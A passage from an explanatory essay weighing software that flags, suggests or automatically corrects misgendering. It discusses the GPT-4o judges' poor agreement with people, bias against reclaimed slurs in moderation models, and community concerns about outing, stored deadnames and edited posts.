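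Sitaram and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge the summaries, but it agreed poorly with people about contradictions, scoring only 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, native speakers noticed slightly more contradictions with the guardrails than without, while GPT-4o's ratings showed an improvement. A developer who relied on those ratings would have released guardrails that made the problem worse in those languages.

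Neutral wording is not always a correction. In *Mitigating Bias in Queer Representation within Large Language Models*, Huang and Somasundaram (2024) had three copies of GPT-4o judge in turn whether the pronoun in a sentence was inclusive, with each later copy reviewing the previous decision. The chain flagged "he" and "she" in about 65% of sentences, compared with 33% for a single GPT-4o, and Huang and Somasundaram count every flag as a success. But the program had no information about the people in the sentences. "Helen Marsh is an actor and she is known for her roles in film" would count as a failure unless the program flagged "she". Replacing "she" with "they" would misgender Marsh under Sitaram's rule and possibly under her own.

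### Objections from the people it is meant to help

#### Fluid identities and lists

Some respondents in the 2024 survey thought the idea was unworkable, because a profile turns something fluid and personal into fixed entries in a file. The usual answer is to let people change their profile at any time, list several sets of pronouns and use different ones in different settings. This would suit Noor Vance, who uses "xe" among friends and "they" at work, but not people whose pronouns change several times a day or who don't want to specify any. For those people, the software should probably do nothing, so a blank profile has to mean "don't check", not "use they".

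A collection of profiles is also a list of transgender people, and respondents' fears of theft and profiling apply to governments as well as hackers. The Advocate's *Kansas voided 1,700 licenses* (2026) reported in September that a court was reviewing the state's law on transgender people's driving licences. The case did not involve language software, but people living under such laws may not want another record of their gender.

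Hossain and colleagues reply that any real system should let people opt in and out and should hold their data securely, and they forbid anyone to use their dataset for profiling. These conditions are sensible, but a licence agreement won't stop someone from stealing the data or a court from ordering its disclosure.

It would be safer to avoid a central list where possible. The chatbot that called Marsh "she" and then "he" contradicted itself, and a program could detect that without any information about her. A program that summarises a document can check the pronouns in its summary against those in the document. An email program could store only the pronouns that people have put in their own signatures.

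#### Outing

One respondent wanted software to correct misgendering in academic citations but not in job search materials, presumably because a correction might out the applicant to an employer. A correction could also out Asher, the graduate student, to his adviser.

A program can out someone even if it doesn't change the text. If X put a public label on Councillor Webb's post stating that it misgenders Marsh, every reader would learn that she is transgender. A writing assistant would be riskier if it stored her deadname, because anyone could type "Peter Marsh" into a blank document and see whether the program suggested "Helen". Encrypting the stored names wouldn't prevent this, because the suggestion would still reveal the name. A shared system should therefore not store deadnames, even though the simple detection rules depend on them. Only the people Marsh has chosen to tell should have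 her old name.

#### Censoring the wrong people

Respondents also feared that software would remove posts by gender-diverse people. The best evidence concerns reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves, often with pride. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* mentions that a toxicity algorithm once rated posts by contestants on a drag show as more toxic than posts by white nationalists. The study's own experiment inserted various slurs into 109 sentence patterns from posts by nonbinary users, and six transgender and nonbinary annotators judged which results were harmful. The five models tested did worst on posts whose authors seemed to belong to the targeted group, where the language models' F1 was 24% or lower.

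Newer systems haven't solved this. Chance and Chang tested four language models and four purpose-built moderation systems on 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay people or women. The systems' agreement with members of those communities ranged from slightly below chance to 0.30. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its developers had designed it mainly for requests to chatbots. When the researchers instructed ShieldGemma to allow reclaimed language, it became more lenient towards derogatory posts too.

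Community members didn't agree with one another either. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected the judgements behind that test from 21 people for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. Agreement within each community was between 0.06 and 0.21, where 1 would be perfect, so no single rule about slurs could have satisfied them all.

Misgendering is a bit easier in this respect, because a profile records what each person wants. But software would still wrongly flag the same people. If Marsh posts "Webb told the whole council 'he has no business surveying our bog'" to complain about Webb, a program that has GPT-4's trouble with quotations might flag her for misgendering herself. A platform could exempt what people post about themselves, but it would be harder to exempt what their friends post in their defence.

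#### Free speech and false allies

Some respondents thought that editing people's posts could violate the First Amendment. The amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so X could probably edit posts without violating it, but the moral objection remains. If X changed Webb's "he" to "she", it would publish under his name a sentence that he believes is false. People who think pronouns refer to sex would see this as putting words in his mouth, and so would many people who disagree with them about pronouns. Hiding the post restricts Webb's audience but at least doesn't misrepresent him.

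The edit could also harm Marsh. She might read the altered post, conclude that Webb had changed his mind and ask for his help with something that matters to her. Respondents called this a false sense of allyship. A note saying that the platform had edited the post would prevent the misunderstanding, but readers could then guess the original word.

#### Causes outside the text

Finally, respondents pointed out that changing the words doesn't change the people who write them. This is true of Webb, whose opinion of Marsh wouldn't change if the text were edited. It is much less true of the reporter who copied "Mr Marsh" from an old press release, or the friend who typed "Peter's draft is attached" out of habit, because they would be glad to get it right. A chatbot has no attitude to change, so the text is most of the problem.

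### Flags, suggestions and automatic edits

How harmful a mistake is depends on what the program does with its result. If a program with GPT-4's 2024 scores checked the 1,199 X posts, it would flag 114 of them, 53 wrongly.

If the flags are private, those 53 mistakes do little damage. Marsh could use the flags to hide posts from her own feed, or to collect evidence for a report to the platform. Other people could still read the posts. She would need to give the program her pronouns, but not anyone else's. Private flagging fits the survey best, since detection was the only measure that more than three-quarters of respondents supported everywhere. But it leaves all the work to Marsh, and Webb's post stays up unless it breaks the platform's own rules.

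A suggestion goes to the writer before anyone else reads the text. Some respondents asked for a grammar checker that would make such suggestions as people type. The writer usually knows whether a sentence is a quotation or refers to someone else, so a wrong suggestion wastes a second or two. The checker would help the reporter, the friend and the authors who praised "his method", but Webb could ignore it. Suggestions could also out people, so the program should reveal only what the writer is already entitled to know. Hossain and colleagues didn't test whether writers would accept such suggestions or find them so annoying that they turned the feature off.

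Automatic edits are hard to justify for anything a person wrote. With the same scores, the program would rewrite 53 posts that had nothing wrong with them, some of them by gender-diverse people writing about their own lives. About two-thirds of respondents wanted automatic correction in news articles, but a newspaper has an editor who can approve each change and can tell that the "he" in a quotation from Webb should stay or needs an explanation.

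The case for automatic correction is much stronger when a language model has just written the text. When a student asks a chatbot about Marsh, the company that runs it can check the draft answer against the pronouns on Marsh's university page and correct a stray "he" before the student sees it. Marsh put those pronouns there herself, so the company doesn't need a private file. If the check goes wrong, the company has spoiled a sentence that its own product wrote, and the student can still look at Marsh's page.
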